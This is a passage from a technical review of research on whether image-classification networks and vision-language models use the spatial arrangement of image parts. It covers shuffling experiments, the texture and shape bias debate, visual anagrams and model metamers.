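(BagNets sample regions a few pixels apart, so the actual shares differ slightly, and the evidence matches exactly only if the blocks line up with the sampling positions.)

Suppose that 21% of the regions cross a boundary and no longer provide evidence for any class. If those regions were typical, every class would lose 21% of its score and the ranking would stay the same. The predicted class can change if the lost regions held most of the evidence for the right class, or if the seams resemble part of another object. A BagNet is therefore close to invariant to shuffling when the blocks are much larger than its regions, but not when the two are similar in size.

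BagNets were surprisingly accurate on intact ImageNet images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The figures for 9-pixel regions and ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

| Network | Share of the image in one region | Top-5 accuracy |
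|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel regions | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel regions | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel regions | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 92.9% |

A BagNet with 17-pixel regions matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in computer vision in 2012. One with 33-pixel regions came within about 5 points of ResNet-50. So most ImageNet classes must differ in small details that a network can recognise without knowing where they are in the image.

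Because each region contributes separately to a BagNet's answer, Brendel and Bethge could see which regions had determined it. Animals' eyes and legs often provided strong evidence. Text was evidence for a book jacket, so a BagNet mistook a miniskirt with lettering for one. Fingers in front of a greenish background were evidence for a tench, because people often hold this fish up for a photograph.

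When Brendel and Bethge reduced the strength of the evidence from each region to a yes or no, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original at the best cut-offs. Counting the regions that favor each class is therefore almost enough, much as in Parikh's voting model of how people classify shuffled images.

### Do standard networks work like BagNets?

BagNets show that small regions contain enough information for high accuracy. Standard networks may still use different information, so Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNets more directly.

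Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a program that generates a new picture with the same texture statistics, as measured inside a neural network. VGG-16 correctly classified 90.1% of the original images and 79.4% of the scrambled ones. They say people find the scrambled images much harder, but they give no human scores. The program preserves the kind of features that VGG networks compute, which favours VGG-16. The program also doesn't work for ResNets, so this result can't be extended to them.

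Another test measured whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution to a class's score. In a BagNet, masking two well-separated parts together lowers the score by the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. Five loose wheels can therefore provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a complete bicycle does, because the network adds the evidence from each wheel whether or not there is a frame. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image, one square at a time and then all at once, and compared the effects. For VGG-16, the separate effects added up almost as they would in a BagNet when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper, more accurate networks departed further from simple addition, so they combined information from distant parts more.

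ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost all of its accuracy when images were shuffled in 28-pixel blocks, even though these blocks still contain many complete 17-pixel regions. Those regions are enough for a BagNet trained to use them, so ResNet-50 evidently learned features that need larger regions or that are disrupted by the seams between blocks.

### Moving features instead of pixels

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) avoided seams in the image by shuffling inside the network.

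1. They trained a convolutional network with receptive fields limited to 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels per side, then froze its weights. This base network turns an intact image into a grid of vectors, each of which describes one region.
2. They trained a second network to classify images from these vectors. Its filters combine neighbouring vectors, so it can learn how features lie relative to one another across the whole image.
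3. They moved the vectors to random locations and measured how much accuracy the combined network lost.

The base network processes the picture before anything moves, so it never responds to a false edge. An eye that fits in one receptive field also stays whole, whereas a grid shuffle might cut it in half. The second network still receives unusual combinations of neighbouring vectors, which could lower its accuracy even if the overall arrangement didn't matter. To check this, Farahat and colleagues moved vectors only among nearby locations. Accuracy fell much less than when the vectors could move anywhere, so most of the loss came from disrupting the larger arrangement.

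The experiments used three collections of images: 75,471 black-and-white sketches in 125 classes, 37,322 colour photographs of animals in 50 classes, and ImageNet. Sketches have outlines but no surface texture, so a network has to rely much more on lines and their arrangement. Shuffling the vectors lowered accuracy severely for sketches, moderately for ImageNet and slightly for animals. Accuracy fell most when the base network had small receptive fields.

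Farahat and colleagues also tested whether the second network benefited from arrangement during training. Adding it to a base network with small receptive fields raised accuracy a lot on sketches, but only a little on ImageNet and animals. A second network of the same kind that processed each location separately raised accuracy only slightly, so the added layers alone can't explain the improvement.

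Shuffling the vectors during training reduced the gain for sketches and removed it for the other two collections. This shuffle used the same permutation for every image, but the network applies the same small filters everywhere, and the shuffle had separated the vectors those filters needed to combine.

This is the strongest evidence covered so far that convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement when the classes require it. However, these networks were built in two stages, and the first stage was frozen and often had access only to small regions. A standard network trained as a whole could divide the work differently.

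#### Zebras and water towers

The results also varied between ImageNet classes. For each class that the network had recognised reliably before shuffling, Farahat and colleagues divided the F1 score after shuffling by the score before. F1 penalises both missed images and false alarms. A ratio near 1 means that shuffling the vectors made little difference. With 11-pixel receptive fields, the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 for ImageNet classes and from 0.61 to 0.96 for animals.

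Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, which all have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected classes. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. Burgert and colleagues shuffled pixels instead of vectors and also found that classifying zebras depended unusually little on arrangement. The same network can therefore do well on some shuffled classes and fail on others, a difference that is lost in an average over all of ImageNet.

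Larger receptive fields made the most affected classes much less sensitive. The network may still have been using arrangement, because a vector with a large receptive field can already encode how a tank sits on top of a tower, and moving the vector doesn't change what it encodes.

#### How large an arrangement do they use?

Even for sketches, increasing the base network's receptive field beyond 47 × 47 pixels, about 4% of the image's area, had little effect. Farahat and colleagues conclude that their networks learned arrangements within regions of intermediate size. They found no evidence that the networks used an object's global shape.

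They then searched for the smallest part of each image that a network could still classify. They repeatedly cropped a correctly classified image to 75% of its width and height from each corner, enlarged the crop, and continued as long as the network still classified it correctly. Networks with larger receptive fields could classify smaller crops. The network with the largest receptive fields could recognize a zebra from its face or stripes alone, while the one with 11-pixel receptive fields needed much more of the picture.

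Larger receptive fields let a network use more of an image, but they also let it detect features that combine several details, such as a whole face. One such feature can identify an object alone, whereas many tiny details have to occur together to provide enough evidence. Farahat and colleagues suggest that features of intermediate size are the best compromise, because very small ones occur in too many classes and very large ones vary too much between members of the same class.

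### The dispute over texture

If networks rely on small regions, they could be using surface textures such as fur, small shapes such as eyes, or both. Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate texture from shape with a cue-conflict test, using the same kind of images as Hermann and colleagues, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images with a style-transfer program, combining 160 objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures. The four networks they tested had recognised all the original objects and textures.

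People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 classes. The instructions didn't favour shape or texture. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. This percentage, called shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture was no longer a reliable cue, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. BagNets trained on these images still classified them poorly. With 9-pixel regions, top-5 accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. So small regions are enough for ImageNet partly because its photographs keep their natural textures.

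#### Objections to the test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the images don't isolate texture. When the program transfers elephant skin or a clock face, it also transfers colours and small contours. Geirhos and colleagues originally defined texture broadly enough to include these, and counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture". If a network recognised one of the small bottles by its shape, its answer would still count towards the texture score.

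The transferred texture also covers the background, so it fills much more of the image than the outline does. A network that averages evidence over locations will tend to favour texture as a result. Farahat and colleagues cite a study that supports this objection, in which removing the background substantially reduced the preference for texture.

Burgert and colleagues suspect that the human results were also biased, because people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette. They didn't repeat the test without the icons, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 22% and 96%.

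#### Weakening one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead changed ordinary photographs to weaken one type of feature and measured the loss of accuracy. They shuffled images on a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape, and on a 6 × 6 grid, with blocks about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserved most edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

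Twenty people and twelve networks classified the same 800 images into 16 classes. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose its class from written names. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
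| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

People tolerated shuffling better than any of the convolutional networks, and about as well as CLIP, a vision transformer trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. This comparison was on equal terms, which was not possible in the study by Malik and colleagues. At these block sizes and with these 16 classes, shuffling does not give networks trained on intact images an advantage over people.

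The scoring made the difference between people and networks look larger. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right class a probability above 50%, while people only had to choose the right name. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted the network's most probable class, the score for the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 27.6% to 36.1% for ResNet-50 with basic training and from 64.7% to 74.8% for ConvNeXtV2. But the choice of images favoured the networks, since most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

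The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, so their different training must explain why one kept more than twice as much accuracy as the other on the 6 × 6 grid. One likely reason is CutMix, a form of data augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The seven networks listed as trained with CutMix kept 44% to 73% of their accuracy, and the four without it kept 22% to 42%. These figures exclude CLIP, whose training differed most. The networks also differ in many other ways, and Burgert and colleagues had to compile the training settings from scattered sources. But they acknowledge that such augmentation may resemble shuffling, and the results for patch mixing also support this explanation.

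#### What each method can establish

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Their results count against the idea that ResNet-50 needs fine texture to recognise most objects, but the comparison between features is uneven. By their own measure, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture score, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape score. The shuffle also adds seams, which the filter does not. A larger loss from shuffling may therefore partly reflect a stronger disturbance.

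Weakening a feature that a network uses can also leave its answer unchanged, if other features provide enough evidence. The cue-conflict test avoids this problem by using images whose cues point to different classes, but it only measures which cue determines the network's answer in an artificial image.

The two accounts are closer than their titles make them sound. What Geirhos and colleagues call texture can include small shapes, and Burgert and colleagues think reliance on these small shapes may have produced the original result. Both accounts are compatible with networks that use details much smaller than the object. They disagree about whether those details are mainly surfaces or contours, and neither method cleanly separates the two.

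### What the blocks still contain

Shuffled blocks preserve colour, texture, whole small parts and pieces of background. The evidence on how much each contributes is uneven.

Colour alone seems to contribute little in networks trained on intact photographs. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, most of the networks lost less than 8% of their accuracy when colour was removed. When the researchers both shuffled and smoothed the images, leaving little besides colour, the networks lost almost all their accuracy. The ResNet-50 that recognised many Imagenette pictures by colour alone had been trained on images with every pixel shuffled. Colour can therefore be informative even if ordinary training doesn't teach a network to rely on it alone.

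Texture matters more when there are many classes. When texture was weakened, ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy on the 16 broad classes, but an average of 38% across ImageNet's thousand classes. This may be because texture helps to distinguish similar animals or materials. In the same analysis, shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid reduced accuracy by an average of 76%, and for 88% of the classes the network depended more on local shape than on texture by this measure. The importance of texture also varies with the subject. Networks trained on aerial images relied on it more than those trained on everyday photographs, while several medical classifiers depended heavily on colour.

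Small parts are probably the most important surviving features, though no experiment described here has measured their contribution separately from texture. Brendel and Bethge used a BagNet to find the 100 most informative squares of 8 × 8 pixels in each image, about 13% of its area. Masking these squares lowered the average probability of the leading class to 0.19 for VGG-16, 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for ResNet-152, so standard networks also relied on them. The squares often contained eyes, legs or edges, but could also contain texture.

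How much the background contributes is the least certain. A BagNet largely ignored the forest around a deer but used the greenish background behind a tench. Naseer and colleagues used another network to identify the foreground, then blacked out patches containing half of the foreground in one test and half of the background in another. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 68.1% in one test and 71.3% in the other, although the labels conflict about which result belongs to which test. Either way, removing half of the background lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, but the black squares may have caused some of that loss. A cleaner test would shuffle images of the same objects on plain and natural backgrounds and compare the results.

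## Which networks can tell apart two arrangements of the same pieces?

To find out whether a network that tolerates shuffling still uses how parts are arranged, experimenters need to compare its responses to images that contain the same parts in different arrangements.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, tried this with silhouettes of animals, which have an outline but no fur, colour or background. They cut each silhouette in half across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right, and rejoined the halves. These "Frankensteins", as they called them, keep details of the outline such as ears and paws, but the two halves no longer fit together. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, the Frankensteins confused people but not the convolutional networks. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive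 to object configuration* (2022) reports that changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not help, and that no network could accurately predict people's answers trial by trial.

Silhouettes give a network little information besides the outline, so this result is better evidence of insensitivity to arrangement than high accuracy on shuffled photographs. But a bear and a Frankenstein bear have the same correct label, so a network that used arrangement a little could still classify both correctly. Also, flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette doesn't change the image.

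### A wolf and an elephant from sixteen pieces

For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez built a test in which the right answer changes with the arrangement. It has 72 "object anagrams", each a pair of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The pictures cover nine classes: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

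Doshi and colleagues made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise and removing some of it. A text description guides each estimate. They adapted a method that Geng, Park and Owens had developed for optical illusions:

1. The program starts with random noise and chooses a random order for the sixteen pieces.
2. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the picture, guided by a description of a wolf in black paint on a grey background.
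3. The program moves the pieces into the other order, and the model estimates the noise again, guided by the same description with an elephant instead of a wolf.
4. The program moves the second estimate back into the original order, combines it with the first, and removes some of the combined noise.
5. It repeats these steps until the picture is clear. A second diffusion stage then enlarges the picture from 64 to 256 pixels per side, which makes each piece 64 pixels wide.

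If *z* is the unfinished picture and Π the operation that reorders its pieces, the combined estimate is

*ε* = *ε*(*z*, wolf) + Π⁻¹ *ε*(Π*z*, elephant).

(The published formula has the first animal's description in both places. This must be a misprint, because both orders would then show the same animal.)

The program adjusts the picture until the pieces look like an animal in both orders, so neither order is a damaged version of the other, as a shuffled photograph would be. The seams between pieces therefore shouldn't mark either picture as shuffled.

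### How the score works

The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly:

score(*f*) = (1/*N*) × (number of pairs with *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two pictures in a pair, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the animals they show, and *N* is the number of pairs.

A classifier that is perfectly invariant to shuffling must score zero, because it gives both pictures in a pair the same answer, *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), while the correct answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, are different animals. It could still name one of the two animals in every pair and so be right on half of the single pictures, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. But random guessing scores higher on pairs, because it gets both pictures right in 1/9 × 1/9 of them, or 1.2%.

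ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network can tell apart two arrangements of the same pieces. The vision transformer that Hao and colleagues trained without position embeddings classified 78.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its design would force it to score zero on anagrams whose pieces line up with its patches.

In practice, the pieces in the two pictures do not match perfectly. Doshi and colleagues crop each picture to 224 pixels per side before testing a network, which removes 16 pixels from every edge. A piece at the edge loses a quarter of its area and a piece in a corner loses 44%, so a piece that moves from the centre to a corner gets cropped. One passage in the paper also mentions rotating the pieces, although the assembly formula only changes their positions. These differences might let an invariant classifier score slightly above zero, but the low scores of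 BagNets suggest that the effect is small.

### Scores from 1% to 78%

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows those whose scores they discuss individually, with the number of correct pairs calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Correct pairs, of 72 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel regions | Labelled photographs | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |
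| BagNet, 17-pixel regions | Labelled photographs | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel regions | Labelled photographs | 61.3% | 4 | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | – | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP-G/14 | Images with captions | – | 56 | 77.8% |

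ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The version trained on labelled photographs and the SigLIP version have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the SigLIP version got 39 more of the 72 pairs right. Both have the same general design, so training probably caused the difference. With so few pairs, scores near 24% or 78% have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference between the two versions is far too large to be chance, but the one between ResNet-50 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 means little. Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs. The models kept their ranking, and the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.99.

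BagNets add up evidence from small regions, some of which cross the boundaries between pieces, so they should do well if the animals were recognisable from the boundaries. Doshi and colleagues take the BagNets' low scores as evidence that models can't solve the anagrams this way. The scores rule out boundary clues that fit into 33 pixels and that a network trained on photographs would pick up, but not somewhat larger clues. A region 100 pixels wide can contain most of two neighbouring pieces and still cover only a fifth of the cropped picture. Even with 33-pixel regions, BagNet got four pairs right, which is slightly more than expected, since random guessing would get four or more only about 1% of the time.

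#### People

People took the same test in a small laboratory experiment. They saw 144 pictures in random order, each for 750 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of random grey noise to stop them from processing the picture further. After each picture, they chose one of nine icons. The paper shows their average score only as a line on a chart, but it describes the best models as approaching human level.

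Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons in the cue-conflict test had biased people towards shape. Such a bias matters less here because the two pictures in a pair have the same texture and differ only in arrangement. But the human score is still a rough reference because it comes from a small sample and a single viewing time, so it can't establish that the best models match people.

#### Reasons for a low score other than ignoring arrangement

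A network can also fail because it doesn't recognise animals painted in black on grey. If it named 41% of single pictures correctly and its errors on the two pictures were independent, it would get both right in about 17% of pairs, which is ResNet-50's score. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram pictures successfully. That helps, but an invariant network can also classify one picture in each pair correctly. Counting how often a model gives the same answer to both pictures would be a more direct check. A network that ignores arrangement repeats its answer, whereas one confused by the painting style may give two different wrong answers.

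The painting style could favour models trained on captions, because their training data probably includes more paintings and drawings than ImageNet does. The diffusion model also follows text descriptions, so it may depict a wolf in a way that suits caption-trained models. But captions aren't necessary for a high score, since DINOv2 was trained without them and got 61.1%.

The models also chose their answers in different ways. SigLIP compared each picture with text prompts for the nine animals. Most other models scored ImageNet's thousand classes, and the researchers took the highest score among the classes that belong to each animal. Lizards have eleven such classes but elephants have only three, so a network may favour lizards when no class scores clearly higher than the rest. EVA-CLIP used an ordinary ImageNet classifier and matched SigLIP's score, so SigLIP's text prompts probably don't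 explain its lead over the supervised networks.

All nine classes are animals, and all the pictures come from one diffusion model. The pieces are large, and the test concerns the shape of the whole animal. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network uses finer relations, such as the distance between two eyes, or that it would do as well with vehicles or furniture.

### Training for shape bias barely helps

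Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images improved networks' configural shape scores little or not at all, even though it raises their shape bias.

Two other methods that raise shape bias gave the same result. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to mislead the network, and stronger changes raised shape bias but not the configural shape score. Keeping only the most active units in each layer also raised shape bias without affecting the score.

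One explanation is that shape bias compares two cues. It rises if a network gets better at using shape, but also if it gets worse at using texture. A network that gave a single correct answer by shape and was wrong on every other image would have a shape bias of 100%. Doshi and colleagues therefore used a corrected version:

corrected bias = √(shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)) × √(shape answers / all images).

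With 1,200 images, the network with one correct answer would score about 3%. Across the 86 models, this corrected measure had a correlation of 0.64 with the configural shape score, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

Changing the test images can also raise shape bias without changing the network. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images, the corrected bias rose across their models. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the gain from stylised training.

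Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, question the same inference. They define global structure as the configuration of an object's local components. A network that resists changes of style need not be sensitive to this structure, because it could resist them by relying on small contours, such as the edge of an ear, wherever they lie. Maps of the pixels that most influenced a stylised ResNet-50 often highlighted small fragments instead of the whole object, which Doshi and colleagues describe as consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings.

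### Where networks combine the pieces

DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of 14-pixel patches, which exchange information in a step called attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted this step to find out which of these exchanges were necessary.

In one condition, each patch could exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away, counting horizontal and vertical steps. In the other, it could do so only with patches farther away. The researchers applied the restriction to one layer at a time. They let the class token, the extra vector from which the model computes its answer, receive information from everywhere. They measured the configural shape score and how much the class token had changed.

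Letting patches exchange information only with their neighbours reduced the score sharply, especially in the middle layers, while letting them exchange it only with distant patches changed little. Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchange beyond two patches, or 28 pixels, is both necessary and sufficient for the score.

The comparison is uneven because the two restrictions remove very different numbers of patches. At most 13 patches lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself. Limiting exchange to neighbours therefore cuts off at least 243 of the 256 patches, while limiting it to distant patches cuts off at most 13. Removing 95% of a step's input should do more damage than removing 5%, even if distance itself didn't matter. The ordinary ViT-B/16 is a better comparison, because limiting exchange to neighbours cuts off a similar share of its 196 patches. That restriction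 changed ViT-B/16 less, which suggests that models with high scores do depend more on distant patches.

In a stricter test on four sizes of DINOv2, Doshi and colleagues blocked long-range exchange in every layer either before or after a certain point. The middle layers again mattered most, and later layers could not make up for the loss.

#### From similar pieces to similar animals

This method works only for networks with attention. To include convolutional networks, Doshi and colleagues compared the internal vectors for three types of image pair, with 60 pairs of each:

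- a wolf and an elephant with the same pieces
- a wolf and an elephant with different pieces
- two wolves with different pieces.

The animals varied between pairs. A layer that mainly represents the pieces should produce the most similar vectors for an anagram pair, while one that represents the animal should do so for the two wolves.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces were the most alike. Pictures of the same animal started becoming more alike just past the middle of the network, and by the late layers they were more alike than pictures with the same pieces. At the end of the network, pictures of two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant, were no more alike when they shared pieces than when they didn't.

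In ResNet-50, by contrast, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar through every layer, including the last, and pictures of the same animal became only slightly more similar. Its vectors depended mostly on the pieces, which weakens the explanation that it scored low only because the painted animals were unfamiliar. But that explanation is still possible, because a network that can't recognise a painted wolf wouldn't be expected to group two of them together.

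In models with higher configural shape scores, the animal tended to influence the last layer more (a correlation of 0.80 across all the models) and the pieces tended to influence it less (−0.70). This is partly expected, because the last layer of a successful classifier has to separate the classes. The DINOv2 models are more informative because their main training used no classes, and the correlations among them were even stronger (0.94 and −0.86). But there were only eight of these models, and they are closely related.

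*When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), describes an attempt to separate position information from content information inside these networks. In high-scoring models, position information stayed intact into deeper layers, while exchange with distant patches added information to the description of each part. Removing the influence of context in the middle layers made the configural shape score collapse.

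With scenes, by contrast, four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, were more sensitive to layout in their early stages than in their later ones. Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* by changing either the objects in a scene or their layout. The early sensitivity doesn't require the network to combine parts, because early units respond to particular places and moving any object changes their activity. Classification depends on whether layout information remains available later, when the network can also identify the parts.

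### What leads a network to learn arrangement?

Doshi and colleagues think that high scores come mainly from training that makes a network relate parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2 trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. The student may receive only a small crop of an image while the teacher receives a much larger part, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. Matching an image to its caption might have a similar effect, because a caption describes the whole scene.

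Hermann and colleagues found that cropping lowered shape bias when networks learned from labels. DINOv2 also uses crops, but its target is a detailed description of a larger view instead of a class name. This difference in training objective could explain why similar crops have different effects, although no experiment here tested it. The models also differ in training images and size, so comparing them can't show that the objective was the cause.

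#### Encoding the distance between patches

Instead of using a separate embedding for each location, some transformers encode where patches lie relative to one another. Rotary position embedding, for example, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each patch's position. If *R_m* is the rotation for position *m*, the comparison of a query *q* at position *m* with a key *k* at position *n* becomes

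(*R_m q*) · (*R_n k*) = *q* · (*R*_(*n*−*m*) *k*).

Only the difference between the positions remains, so a network can learn once that an eye lies a certain distance above a mouth and apply this anywhere in the image.

Doshi and colleagues compared versions of ViT-B/16 that encode position differently:

| Position information in ViT-B/16 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| Standard embedding for each location | 23.6% |
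| Relative position | 38.9% |
| Rotary | 51.4% |
| Rotary and standard | 51.4% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.6% |
| Mixed rotary and standard | 52.8% |

Training on labelled images can therefore produce a network that gets half the pairs right, without captions or a teacher network. Some of the gain may come from other training settings, if those also differed between the versions. Naseer and colleagues found that position embeddings added little information, which may be both because the embeddings encoded position poorly and because the networks did not need it.

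#### When the parts alone are not enough

James Elder speculated in remarks published by AZoLifeSciences that networks will match people's sensitivity to arrangement only if they learn a wider range of object tasks than just naming categories. Work with simpler images and with faces also suggests that the task matters.

Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, used composite letters that networks could identify either by local features or by configuration. They trained some networks with only one kind of cue and compared their performance under new conditions. Networks trained on configuration generalised robustly to rotated and resized stimuli, and to arrangements built from new features. When both cues were available, the networks relied mainly on configuration.

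The opposite happens with many photographs, perhaps because fur or an eye is often an easier cue than the relation between parts. In the letters, either local features or the relation between parts could give the answer. The experiment shows that networks don't have a general preference for local features, but it can't measure how strong that preference would be for natural images.

Arrangement matters more for recognising faces. Nearly every face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the presence of these parts doesn't identify the person. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested two convolutional networks trained to recognise faces, an Inception network and a ResNet. Both detected changes in facial configuration as well as changes in the features themselves. Convolutional networks can therefore represent arrangement when telling the classes apart depends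 on it, which agrees with the results of Farahat and colleagues on sketches.

### Jigsaw puzzles for vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Researchers have tested their use of arrangement by giving them shuffled pieces and asking for the original order. This task differs from classification because a model might recognise a dog in a shuffled image and still fail to work out where each piece belongs, or match the edges of the pieces without recognising the dog. But a model that discards the order of the pieces can't solve the puzzle.

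*Jigsaw-Puzzles* (2025) tested 24 vision-language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them for the task. It compared them with people on a subset of 220 images, treating human performance as an upper limit. These models are now several generations old, so their results don't show how current systems would perform.

*Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) uses puzzles to train models. It cuts each of 118,000 everyday photographs into a 3 × 3 grid, and the model has to give the correct position of every piece. A random guess almost never gets the complete order right, but on average it puts one of the nine pieces (11%) in the correct place. Scores for complete orders and single pieces therefore need different baselines.

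Exact scoring can also underestimate a model. *JigShape* (2026) points out that square pieces of sky, grass or wall may look the same. If a landscape has three interchangeable pieces of sky, six orders produce the same picture, so a perfect solver would match the recorded order only one time in six. *JigShape* argues that scores on such puzzles can't distinguish poor spatial reasoning from ambiguity in the puzzle. Its own puzzles, with grids from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16, have pieces whose shapes allow only one solution, which a conventional puzzle-solving program confirms.

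Object anagrams avoid this problem because the answer is the name of an animal, and swapping two identical pieces doesn't change it. They also test a more limited ability, because a model can name both animals in a pair without being able to describe where any piece is.

### How one network can do both

A network can classify shuffled photographs correctly and also tell the two pictures in an anagram apart. Suppose that it chooses between "wolf" and "elephant" by adding up two kinds of evidence. The pieces alone give "wolf" a lead of *L* points, wherever they lie, and the arrangement gives *A* points to the animal it depicts. The lead of "wolf" is then

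*L* + *A* when the pieces form a wolf, and *L* − *A* when they form an elephant.

The network gets both pictures right only if the first total is positive and the second is negative. For a positive *A*, this means *L* must lie between −*A* and *A*. If the shuffled arrangement of an ordinary wolf photograph favours neither animal, the network still classifies it correctly as long as *L* is positive for that photograph. The two conditions concern different images, so one network can satisfy both.

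The table shows what happens if *A* is always 1 and the softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

| Image | *L* | Pieces arranged as a wolf | Pieces rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a wolf, then shuffled | 3 | 98% wolf | 95% wolf |
| Anagram with ambiguous pieces | 0.5 | 82% wolf | 62% elephant |
| Anagram with wolf-like pieces | 1.2 | 90% wolf | 55% wolf (wrong) |

In the first anagram, the pieces fit both animals about equally well, so their arrangement decides the answer. In the second, rearranging the pieces lowers the probability of "wolf" from 90% to 55%, but the network still fails. A low configural shape score therefore means that arrangement seldom decides the answer, though it may still influence the probabilities.

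In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people tolerated shuffling about as well as CLIP did, and they can also recognise the animals in anagrams. Other transformers that, like CLIP, were trained on captions are among the highest scorers on anagrams. Doshi and colleagues did not test their models on shuffled photographs, so their results don't show whether the models with the highest scores also tolerate shuffling best.

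## What else can networks ignore that people cannot?

A grid shuffle tests one change that a researcher chose in advance, but a network may also ignore changes that nobody thought to try. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers, which an ImageNet classifier reduces to 1,000 class scores. A huge number of images must therefore share the same scores, and shuffled photographs are only a tiny fraction of them.

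Researchers can look for other changes that a network ignores by choosing a response and having a program search for images that produce it. Vision scientists call stimuli "metamers" if they differ physically but look the same to a person, such as a pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green light. A model metamer is an image that produces the same response in a network as some other image.

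Shuffled images can also be model metamers. For a vision transformer without position embeddings, every ordering of the patches is a metamer of the intact image once the network has averaged its patch vectors. For other networks, nobody knows in advance what the metamers will look like.

### Building an image from a layer's response

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built metamers as follows.

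1. They chose a photograph and a layer of the network, and recorded all the activity in that layer, *A*.
2. They passed an image of random noise through the same network and recorded the activity it produced, *A*′.
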